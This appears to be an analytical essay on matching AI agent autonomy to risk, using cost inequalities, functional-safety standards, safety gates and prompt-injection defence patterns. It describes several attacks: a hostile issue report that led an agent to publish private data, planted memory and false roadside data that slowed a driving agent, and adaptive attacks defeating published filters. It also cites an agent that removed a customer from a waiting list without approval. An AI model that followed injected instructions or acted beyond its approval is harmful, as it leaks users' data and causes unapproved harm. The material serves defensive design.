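Checkpoints and escalation reduce autonomy, while delegation increases it. The other three tactics change scope. Fencing is especially useful because the tool rejects forbidden requests, so the limit holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

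Safin and Balta apply the tactics to a public organisation that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first, an official approved each dispatch. As the classifier improved, the designers replaced this checkpoint with escalation, so that only documents classified with low confidence went to an official. The paper gives neither the error rate nor the confidence threshold, so it is hard to judge whether the designers removed the checkpoint at the right time.

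They rate these emails as reversible because a recipient can correct a mistake. That is true of a misdirected receipt, but if someone's medical letter goes to the wrong department, forwarding it won't undo the disclosure.

In their other example, an agent turns the written criteria of public funding programmes into executable rules and saves them to a database without anyone approving each rule. Applicants check the project profile that the system extracts from their description, and the system tells them when it can't confirm their eligibility. Safin and Balta rate the saved rules as reversible, but a wrong rule could mislead every applicant until someone finds it, and their scope scale doesn't account for this exposure.

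### When an agent is worth its risk

The scales describe the options, but a designer still needs a way to choose. One is to use an agent only if

V > ΔH + C

*V* is the yearly value the agent adds compared with the best alternative. *ΔH* is the agent's expected harm minus the alternative's, since the alternative makes mistakes too. *C* is the yearly cost of controls such as logging, testing and restricted access.

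Giving a component more autonomy should benefit the whole system. Safin and Balta point out that improving a step that is not the bottleneck may leave overall throughput unchanged. If customers wait two days for a clerk to review unclear cases, they won't notice that an agent gathered the evidence ten minutes sooner.

All the figures for the refund system, including its losses, are invented. A script could gather evidence for most requests, but in 1,200 cases a year the records are not where it looks, perhaps because an order arrived in two parcels or was a gift. A clerk then spends half an hour searching for them, at €30 an hour. An agent that did this work would save €18,000 a year.

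The evidence agent would also sometimes miss a record or attach the wrong one. Suppose this leads to about 33 extra wrong decisions a year at €60 each, or roughly €2,000. This harm occurs in later components, but it belongs in the evidence agent's calculation because it starts there. Controls cost €5,000. The agent is worth €11,000 a year more than the script, so the shop should use the agent, with read-only access.

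In the payment component, an agent could sort out failed transfers, such as those to expired cards. There are 50 a year, and each takes a clerk 40 minutes, so the agent would save €1,000 a year. It would lose €25,000 a year through errors, compared with €500 for a rule-based component that makes one €5,000 error every ten years. The added harm of €24,500 far exceeds the saving, so payments should use rules. Having a clerk check the agent's transfers wouldn't be worthwhile, because even at one minute each, checking 10,000 transfers would cost €5,000, five times what the agent saves.

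The choice is closer for eligibility. Suppose rules can settle 9,000 requests and pass the other 1,000 to a clerk, who spends ten minutes on each, at a total cost of €5,000. Suppose also that the rules and the clerk together make 65 errors a year, which cost €3,900, and that an unsupervised agent's errors would cost €12,000. Using the agent would save the €5,000 for the clerk's time but add €8,100 of harm from errors.

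The agent would break even if it made about 148 errors a year instead of 200, not counting the cost of controls. A better model could therefore change this assignment, but fraudsters could easily cancel the gain if they found a wording that the agent always accepts.

The choice is simpler for the other three components. Rules handle free-text messages badly, but one model call is enough to extract the order number and complaint. One call is also enough for replies, with the model writing the explanation and code inserting the decision, the amount and the customer's address. For both tasks, an agent would add risk and almost no value. Rules are enough to calculate the amount because it only requires arithmetic on known prices.

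| Component | Control | Limits on scope | Person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | Model step | No tools | None |
| Gathering evidence | Agent | Reads only the current customer's records | Reviews a sample of case files |
| Deciding eligibility | Rules | No outside connections | Decides unclear cases |
| Calculating the amount | Rules | Reads price records | None |
| Paying | Rules | Pays only to the original payment method, up to a cap | Investigates when payments reach the cap |
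| Replying | Model step | Code fixes the recipient and the sum | Answers follow-up complaints |

Forecasts of rare failures can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which matters more for some of these choices than for others. If the payment agent's losses were only €2,500, it would still add €2,000 of harm to save €1,000, so rules would still be better. But if the evidence agent's harm were ten times the estimate, or €20,000, the shop would lose money by using it. To check this estimate, the shop could first run the evidence agent on old cases where staff already know which records matter.

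### Where an absolute limit has to replace the inequality

The inequality compares averages, so an agent can satisfy it while carrying a risk that no sensible owner would accept. The 1-in-400 chance of a ruinous €10 million loss averages only €25,000 a year, so an agent with that risk would pass if it brought in €30,000 a year and its controls cost €4,000.

The shop should therefore decide which losses are unacceptable before it does any arithmetic. On an average day it receives 27 requests of about €60 each, or about €1,620 in total. It might set a limit of €5,000 a day, after which payments stop until someone has investigated. The limit also applies to the rule-based payment component, because a faulty script can repeat an error very quickly.

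Harms with no agreed price also need absolute limits. The €2,000 for the evidence agent covers wrong refunds but not leaked customer records. The shop could require that the agent be unable to open other customers' records or send anything outside the company. If the shop can't enforce these limits, it should use the script and give up the €11,000.

Legal requirements sometimes limit a component's autonomy, and a large saving doesn't justify breaking them. Safin and Balta note that data protection rules can restrict which records an agent may access, and that other requirements reserve some decisions for people.

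### What designers do now

Developers already restrict agents much as the argument implies they should, though not always for the same reasons. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams about the risks of agents they were building. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, consequences and controls.

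Fifteen developers limited how far their agents could adapt, for instance with predetermined actions or fixed response formats. Eight restricted the agent's tools and environment, seven had people confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier or narrower goals. One developer replaced keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries, which made the product more adaptable but less repeatable. That developer said the agent now ran as a "predefined workflow".

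Twelve developers described a trade-off between using these restrictions to reduce risk and preserving the agent's performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves used language models.

The developers also gave priority to risks that threatened the agent's performance, adoption by users, legal compliance or the business, and gave less attention to privacy and job losses. A company that matched autonomy to these priorities might protect its product but leave its users' data poorly protected.

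The counts show what developers mentioned, not how common each control is. A developer who discussed tool restrictions for one risk might also use human approval for another. All 35 developers worked for one company and had already dealt with agents' risks, so they were probably more careful than most.

Public templates show less human involvement. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 workflows from n8n, a platform where users build automations by connecting blocks on a screen. It traced whether a language model's output could reach an action in an outside service, such as sending an email, within six steps.

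| Path from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through rules, parsing or other program logic | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Through a person | 167 | 2.78% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Tang and colleagues counted a workflow as involving a person if any one of its paths did, so some of the 167 workflows in that count may also contain unsupervised actions. They also required clear signs of approval, so they may have missed informal reviews. The middle steps in the largest group might check for danger or only reformat the text.

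The study also didn't score the actions for risk. A model that posts a summary to a team chat may need no approval, while one that emails customers might. So the study shows that people rarely require human approval before a model acts, but not whether they require it for the riskiest actions. Also, many templates are examples or tutorials, and companies may add safeguards before using them.

One template they examined closely resembles the refund assignment. A model extracts the details from an uploaded invoice, and then code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. Ambiguous invoices go to a person, who marks them as paid or unpaid or archives them. The model influences what happens but never acts directly. However, the code doesn't compare the extracted amount with the original invoice, so a plausible misreading could pass every check.

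The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had mostly settled on two patterns. Some used agents internally for work that staff could review or software could verify, such as programming. Others gave agents narrow customer-facing roles with strict safeguards. Reid and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between an agent's operating scope and the risk of using it, which supports the view that good practice matches autonomy to risk. But they spoke to only a selection of companies and measured no outcomes, so their findings are evidence only of what companies consider prudent.

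### Official advice and its limits

The strictest official guidance, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, summarises the advice on access as "limiting agent autonomy", although access concerns an agent's scope rather than its autonomy.

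The guidance also covers high-impact actions, even if agents are meant to do only low-risk work, partly because an agent approved for a harmless task may move on to a riskier one. A follow-up published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) on 11 August describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

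To prevent such cases, the guidance recommends explicit control flows and human approval before high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. An agent that fails to recognise a dangerous case won't pause, so designers should limit how much they rely on it to escalate. In the refund system, fixed rules rather than a model's judgement determine which eligibility cases go to a clerk.

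The guidance suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. This is less convincing because the IBM developers worry that model-based controls are inconsistent. Agents built on the same model might also make the same mistake.

A strict reading of the guidance would rule out the shop's evidence agent because the agent handles personal data. The inequality favours the agent by €11,000 a year, but the guidance sets a limit without weighing benefits. Such a limit is understandable in advice for governments and critical infrastructure, where a wrong estimate could be disastrous, but it may be too cautious for a small shop with enforceable read-only access.

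Singapore's framework leaves more room for autonomy. IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access at the planning stage and to require human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It acknowledges that continuously overseeing every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. One of the framework's examples requires approval only for payments above a set amount, which is close to an absolute limit. IMDA also reports that most agent systems in companies already combine deterministic rules with some autonomy.

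Reid and colleagues list possible controls for each type of failure and leave the choice to the organisation. They argue that the right choice depends too much on the likelihood and severity of harm in each deployment, and on what the controls cost, to prescribe one. The same kind of failure may justify very different controls in two organisations.

This is a good objection to a fixed table that assigns controls to risk levels, and to a blanket rule about sensitive data. It is weaker against the inequality, which uses the organisation's own figures for value, harm and cost, so a bank and a shop could apply it to the same payment agent and reach different answers. In practice, though, many organisations don't have those figures. Ten of the IBM developers reported trouble assessing risks, and an organisation in that position may be better off with a simple, cautious rule.

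Reid and colleagues raise a more basic problem for the premise about confinement. They argue that failures in multi-agent systems can't be reduced to failures of individual agents, so organisations need to govern the system as a whole. Choosing controls one component at a time could miss such failures even if every estimate were correct. The refund assignment reduces this danger because it contains only one agent. In the tightly limited systems that Reid and colleagues describe, often only one agent is active at a time, which leaves little room for failures between agents. But the eligibility rules still depend on facts from the shop's evidence agent, so a false delivery date can produce a wrong refund even if every rule works correctly.

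## Keeping the safety function separate from the agent

Engineers who build chemical plants, trains and cars have long dealt with unreliable components, often by leaving them in place and putting the protection in a separate, simpler system that works whatever the components do. If this also works for agents, a designer could give an agent more freedom in a high-risk job, because the agent's errors would no longer determine how much harm occurs.

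### Safety integrity levels

This kind of protection belongs to a branch of engineering called functional safety. Its basic unit is the safety function, which responds to a specific dangerous event by bringing equipment to a safe state or keeping it there. A talk on AI and functional safety at the ISA SafeSec event (2024) used the example of a pressure vessel. Sensors measure the pressure, a programmable controller applies a fixed rule to the readings, and a valve shuts off the flow when the rule requires it.

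The international standard IEC 61508 gives each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), depending on how far it has to reduce the risk. These are the levels for functions that have to act no more than about once a year:

| Level | Permitted chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
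| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel would become dangerous once every 10 years, and the owner will tolerate a rupture once every 5,000 years. The shut-off may then fail in at most 1 of 500 emergencies, which requires SIL 2.

Testing can rarely establish such figures for software. By the 3/N rule, it takes about 1,500 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500, and about 30,000 to meet even the least demanding end of SIL 4. The standard therefore also lists methods for writing and checking software, and its recommendations become stricter as the SIL rises.

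As in the four-premise argument, higher risk calls for more rigour. But the SIL applies to the safety function, not the equipment it protects. A dangerous plant can therefore have a complicated main controller that sometimes fails, as long as the shut-off is good enough.

### The advice against AI

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) reports that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test, and it may be harder to show that the software meets its requirements and has no built-in design faults. The standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices.

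This is weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use such a technique by justifying it to the safety assessor. The entry's title, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is also narrower than people often assume. It suggests AI that repairs faults while a system runs. Sovrano and Masetti read the entry as practically forbidding AI in many critical systems, and they find the related standards for railways, machinery and the process industry just as strict. Their reading is reasonable because the objections about predictability and testing apply to almost any large learned model.

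The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), so the advice in the 2010 edition still applies. Voting on the new edition's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC registered the final text of the software part in June.

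The new edition will probably replace a general warning with a distinction between kinds of AI. According to the scope published by BSI, Britain's standards body, the draft of the first part covers software that existing safety methods can fully verify. It also covers software that they can partly verify, if the developer meets additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The first part excludes software that no known method can verify, but the scope BSI published for the software part seems to include it.

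Other industries are also accepting limited uses of AI. *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to the European standard for railway software, would acknowledge AI's potential in areas not critical to safety.

### Sorting AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify it

The distinction in the new edition comes from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469. India adopted the same text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. It sorts uses of AI in two ways, starting with the AI's role. (The examples for A1, B1 and B2 are invented.)

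| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A model decides when to shut a valve |
| A2 | Runs inside the system but cannot make decisions automatically | A model diagnoses faults |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | A tool helps to write the valve's control code |
| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot | A tool helps to write a fault display |
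| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model changes how often a safety system has to act |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and, because of separation, cannot affect it | A model runs in an isolated "sandbox" |

The other way of sorting is by technology class. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. Class III covers AI for which no known methods would do so.

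Parts of the same component can fall into different classes. Under TR 5469, the basic software libraries beneath a neural network are in class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in class II or III. A large language model is a very large neural network, so it probably belongs in class III. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems remains an open question.

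| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Class III models may be used only at level D. Improving such a model might move it to class II, but a designer can also leave it unchanged and remove it from the safety function. At level D the model may continue to learn while in use, whereas at the other levels it may learn only during development.

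ISO/IEC is writing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Its scope includes using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI. The comment period for the draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, and that part was still a draft that autumn. The new edition of IEC 61508 may therefore come out before the requirements it relies on for class II.

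### A warning system for hydrogen leaks

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applied level D to ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns at concentrations of 4% to 75% in air and can build up in the enclosed space around a ship's tank connections. Ordinary sensors show only the current concentration, so operators can't see how fast the danger is growing.

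During the first 10 seconds of a leak, a group of small neural networks in the AI system uses readings from 29 sensors to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. Another model then forecasts the gas concentration throughout the room and estimates the uncertainty of each forecast. Operators see the forecast in a control room and can take preventive measures early.

A conventional controller handles the emergency shutdown without using the forecast. It closes the valves and stops the pumps when the measured concentration reaches 4%. Other components check the AI's input data and look for unusual behaviour, and operators can override the AI's output. Flehmig and colleagues point out that faults in these checks might trigger unnecessary action but could not disable the shutdown.

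This separation makes it acceptable to use a fairly imprecise model. The concentration forecasts were off by about 1.8 percentage points on average, which is large compared with a threshold of 4%, although the average includes much higher concentrations where such an error matters less. Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the models on data from a 5.8-metre channel, not a ship. These limitations would be alarming in a shutdown controller, but a forecast can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

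The system's classification at level D is debatable. The forecast is meant to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, and changing how often a safety system has to act is TR 5469's example of level C. At that level, class II models would have to meet additional requirements, and no adequate methods exist for class III models.

The shutdown could also be needed more often. Operators might trust a reassuring forecast and put off measures they would otherwise have taken. If this led to five times as many emergencies, the shutdown would fail to prevent five times as many accidents, even though it had not changed.

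The forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensors. If several sensors read too low, the shutdown could come too late and the forecast would probably be too low as well, so the operators would get no warning from either.

### Propose, check, fall back

The hydrogen models only give advice. An agent that acts needs a gate between its decisions and their effects:

1. The agent proposes an action.
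2. The gate checks the action and the current situation against fixed limits.
3. If the action is within the limits, the system carries it out.
4. If it is not, the gate blocks it and a fallback takes over.
5. The agent may resume once the system is safely within its limits.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version of this separation, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller with good performance runs a machine most of the time, with a simple, verifiable controller on standby. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

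The gate has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Engineers first work out *R*, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. If the machine is in state *x* and the complex controller proposes action *u*, the gate allows the action only if

f(x, u) ∈ R

where *f*(*x*, *u*) is the state the machine will be in at the next check. Nobody has to prove that the complex controller is correct. The proof covers only the simple controller, the gate and the prediction *f*.

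*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) describes a similar gate between language-model agents and a car's driving controls. One agent talks to the driver and remembers their preferences. Another proposes a driving strategy, such as a lane change or target speed. Neither can control the brakes or steering directly. A rule-based check compares the proposal with limits on acceleration and distance to other vehicles, and with road geometry and traffic law. It can approve the proposal, send it back for revision or replace it with a more cautious one.

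The check is stateless, meaning that it evaluates each proposal without any record of earlier ones. This leaves no memory for an attacker to corrupt, but it also prevents the check from detecting patterns that develop over several decisions.

Suppose the refund shop let an agent handle payments after all, with a gate that rejects any refund larger than the customer's original payment. The gate would catch an agent that turned €60 into €6,000. If the remaining errors cost at most about €60 each, five errors a year would cost at most about €300 instead of €25,000. But a stateless gate would approve the same €60 refund ten times, because each transfer is acceptable by itself. To prevent this, the gate would have to record what the shop has already refunded on each order.

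An agent still probably wouldn't be worthwhile. It would save €1,000 a year but add almost €300 of harm, leaving about €700, which is probably too little to pay for its controls. Rules remain the better choice for payments, but now because an agent adds little value there.

### Three layers instead of one

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single gate can make an agent safe, because the information the gate would need becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water to anyone who needs it, and not disturb residents during rest periods.

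One layer checks the robot's plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or has the robot enter a room during a rest period. The next layer uses sensors to check whether the robot may operate in the current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is taking place, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor. The last layer limits the force of the robot's arm while the robot moves, and stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

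The layers follow assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each layer guarantees the conditions that the next one assumes. The motion layer can guarantee that the robot avoids collisions only if the layer before it has kept the robot in conditions where its sensors and brakes work. Bensalem and colleagues express these guarantees as probabilities because a language model can produce different plans from the same instruction.

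Their claim that three layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition. A single component could collect information at all three times, but they would count it as three layers. Their more useful point is that a check on a plan can't replace a check on the surroundings or on the movement itself. In a purely digital system such as the refund shop, the motion layer would have little to check.

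### Splitting a safety requirement in a car

Carmakers have a formal way to divide responsibility between an AI and a gate. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. This gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A (lowest) to D (highest). Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

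It may be impossible to develop a large neural network to ASIL D. Designers can instead use what the standard calls ASIL decomposition, splitting the ASIL D requirement between two elements as C and A, B and B, or D and QM.

Suppose a car must not accelerate into a stationary vehicle, and this requirement is ASIL D. An AI plans the car's speed, while a simple monitor measures the gap with its own radar and brakes if the gap becomes too short. If the developers split the requirement into D and QM, they build the monitor to ASIL D and the AI to ordinary quality standards. The safety case (the documented argument that the car is safe) then doesn't depend on the AI, although the monitor is no easier to build. If they split it into B and B, they would have to show that the AI meets ASIL B, which might still be too hard.

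The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent and each can satisfy the original requirement by itself. If the monitor took its distance readings from the AI's camera software, it would miss every vehicle that the AI missed. Failure of a shared power supply could also disable both.

Programs that share a computer need separation too, so that one can't overwrite another's memory or use up the processor time the other needs. A draft of the software part of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has an annex on preventing such interference. An agent that can edit the gate's code, or crash the gate by filling the computer's memory, isn't effectively separate from it.

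Sovrano and Masetti noted that ISO 26262 did not mention AI. ISO (2024) has since published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on how to apply the standard to AI systems.

### When a gate makes an agent's errors harmless

It is tempting to conclude that an agent behind a safe gate can do no harm. For this to be true, five conditions have to hold:

- Someone can write down which states are unsafe.
- The gate has accurate information about the current state.
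- The gate acts in time.
- A safe fallback exists.
- The agent and the gate do not fail together.

**Writing down what is unsafe.** A speed limit is easy to write as a rule because the gate only has to compare two numbers, but it doesn't catch speeds that are dangerously low. Eslami and Yu planted a false note in their agent's memory, suggesting that the car should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal problems. In eight simulated situations, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, and the gate approved all the lower speeds. Eslami and Yu describe these speeds as physically safe, but a car doing 40 km/h among much faster traffic could cause a rear-end collision.

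An email can be much harder to check. Suppose a customer tells the refund shop that her kettle makes her fingers tingle and asks for her money back. The reply component sends a polite message to the correct address, saying that the 30-day refund period has passed and that the kettle should be fine once it dries out. The tingling may mean the metal casing is live, so this advice could kill her. A gate can check the recipient, the sum, the length and any links, but nobody can list every sentence that would be dangerous to some customer.

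Proponents reply that rules can cover more than numbers. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, which prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, and Agent-C, which perfectly followed rules about the order of actions in retail and airline tests. In a shop, such a rule might require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing an address. These results are encouraging for actions that software can easily recognise, such as deleting a file, but less relevant to the kettle email, where the action is allowed and the danger is in the meaning.

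Another reply is to have a second model check the meaning. Eslami and Yu suggest a monitoring agent with very limited access that feeds its findings to the fixed gate but can never override it, so the system still has the gate if the monitor fails. The monitor might well recognise a live kettle, but the shop would then depend on a model's judgement, and the monitor's rare misses would be as hard to rule out as the agent's.

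A gate needs accurate information to check an agent's decisions. The refund gate can read the original payment from the shop's own accounts, which customers can't alter, but a vehicle gate may have to rely on outside information. In another test, Eslami and Yu sent the driving agent false roadside information about a lower speed limit. The agent's target speed on a highway fell from about 90 km/h to 36 km/h, and the gate approved the new speed. A false message that raised the limit could be more dangerous if the gate took its own limit from the same message.

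Eslami and Yu recommend comparing such information with maps, other sensors and earlier readings. This helps when the sources are separate, though it doesn't solve the wider problem of keeping planted instructions away from an agent.

A gate can hold a refund in a queue while checking it, but a gate that stops a moving car must act while the car still has room to brake. At 72 km/h (20 metres per second), a car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. If the gate takes half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres first, so the gate must start responding at least 35 metres from a wall. If it waited until 25 metres, the car would hit the wall at about 45 km/h.

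Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that three successive checks may be too slow for fast control. They limit their proposal to agents whose planning takes longer than the checks, and suggest running some checks in parallel. Eslami and Yu similarly conclude that a vehicle needs a fast, fixed gate for when checks on meaning take too long.

The safe fallback depends on the system and its situation. A ship refuelling with hydrogen can stop and wait with its valves closed, although the shutdown is expensive and disruptive. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the 777's fallback had to be another flight controller. A car can usually stop safely in a car park, but stopping in a motorway tunnel could cause a crash. If an agent answers calls to a poison helpline, blocking its advice may be as dangerous as letting it give the wrong advice.

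Bensalem and colleagues propose reducing an agent's freedom in steps. The system might first restrict the plan or slow the robot, and then hand control to a person or stop safely. This is better than having only full autonomy or shutdown, but a handover only works if someone is ready to take over.

A fallback that takes over too often makes the agent pointless. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple, a component may behave just like its limiter. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a very cautious layer could satisfy their safety guarantee by blocking every action. They reply that VeriGuard, which combines verified policies with monitoring, stopped nearly all attacks without greatly reducing the agent's success at its tasks. This shows that the trade-off between safety and usefulness can be small, at least where designers can state the policies precisely.

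The hydrogen shutdown uses a conventional controller, so a flaw in the AI's training can't affect it. The refund shop wouldn't have this protection if the same language model wrote and approved its replies. A model that attributes the tingling to damp when writing the email will probably make the same mistake when reviewing it.

Using two different models helps, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading models share much of their training data and that every layer examines the same plan. For AI systems that check each other, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, sensors, hardware and types of AI. Even a rule-based gate can share an error with the agent if the same engineer wrote the agent's instructions and the gate's limits from a mistaken specification.

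A safety function guards against one specific dangerous event, and engineers add separate functions for other events, so a gate doesn't have to make every error harmless. Eslami and Yu argue on similar grounds that vehicles still need a fixed gate, even though their attacks got past it. The planted note could make the car drive too slowly, but a gate with accurate sensors would still block a speed that put the car on course for a collision.

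This reply is convincing only if the designer checks which serious harms have a gate. In the refund shop, a limit on refunds per order covers overpayment, but no similar limit covers dangerous advice. Searching customers' messages for words such as "shock" or "fire" would miss the complaint about the kettle. Instead, the shop could send every complaint about an electrical product to a clerk. The product category is already in the order record, so this gate would not depend on interpreting the customer's mention of tingling. The clerk would have to read many harmless complaints, and the gate would still miss dangerous advice about products that aren't electrical, such as a wobbly ladder.

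## Keeping hostile input from choosing the system's actions

Refund limits and checks on electrical products protect the shop from its models' own mistakes. But anyone can write the message that starts the refund system, and some people will write messages meant to cause mistakes. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the model has to read, and the model follows them.

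Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces prompt injection to applications joining the user's instructions and untrusted text into one stream. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey the instructions and treat the untrusted text purely as information.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an attack that the company Invariant Labs reported in 2025. A programmer asks an agent to look at the problem reports on her public software project. The agent can also read her private projects. An attacker has written one of the reports, which contains instructions to collect information about her and publish it in the public project. The agent follows them and publishes private data there.

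This was possible because the agent chose its next action after reading the report. In a fixed sequence, code sets the steps before any hostile text arrives, so the text can't add one. The choice between rules and an agent therefore affects security as well as reliability.

Another defence is to search incoming text for hostile instructions and remove them. Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1% and keep using it. Dongol cites research in which researchers got past twelve published defences by tailoring their attacks to each one. Most of those defences had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. It is safer to assume that some hostile text will alter the model's behaviour, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

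### Six patterns, from least freedom to most

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. It proposes six patterns, most of which differ in how much they still let the model decide.

The strictest design is the action selector, in which a model translates each request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the latest order or point the customer to the password settings. A hostile message can make it pick the wrong action, but every action on the list should be safe. The chatbot can't help with requests the designer didn't foresee or respond to the results of its actions.

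In plan-then-execute, the model writes its own list of actions before it reads any outside data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss at a known address. A hostile calendar invitation can't add another email or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. This pattern doesn't work for tasks where each step depends on what the last one found, such as the shop's search for records of an order that arrived in two parcels. The plan also has to be narrow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still move sensitive ones to a public folder.

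Willison (2023) proposed the dual-model pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a named placeholder. The privileged model can pass the placeholder to a tool without reading the answer, and ordinary code fills in the value when the tool runs. The privileged model can keep planning as it works, but an attacker can still control what is in the placeholder. The system also can't do a job whose steps are in the untrusted text, such as "do everything Julia asks for in her email".

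A simpler version, called map-reduce, gives each document to a separate quarantined model that can return only a restricted answer. If an assistant is collecting this month's invoices, each model returns "yes" or "no" for whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a convincing invoice.

Code-then-execute leaves the model the most freedom. The model writes a whole program, with conditions, tool calls and calls to quarantined models, and the program then runs on the untrusted data. The model can solve any task it can express as a program in advance, but not tasks with a step that nobody could anticipate before reading the data. Hostile text can still alter the values in the program and influence which branch runs.

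The sixth pattern, context minimisation, can be added to any of these to deal with hostile users. Once a model has turned the user's message into a query, the system deletes the message so that it can't influence the model that writes the answer. The refund shop could write its replies this way, using only the decision and the reason. But if a customer mentioned that her kettle makes her fingers tingle, the reply couldn't address it.

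### Why a fixed plan is not enough

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that these patterns can have. Control-flow integrity means the planner fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. A fixed plan provides this but not data-flow security, which also requires that untrusted text can't manipulate the values those tools receive or the values that decide between branches.

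Willison illustrates the gap with a request to send a document to Bob, whose address is in meeting notes. A quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with them, the model may return the attacker's address. The plan then runs as written but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by tracking where each value came from. Willison explains it with a user who wants to remind Bob about a meeting the next day and says that Bob's address is in the latest email:

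1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, asks a quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that the contents are untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only text in the format of an email address.
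4. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If it knows Bob's address, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

The format check in step 3 wouldn't catch a false address, since an attacker's address can be formatted like any other. The policy in step 5 would, but somebody has to write it and keep it up to date. If the system asks about every unfamiliar address, the user may start approving them without looking. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both problems.

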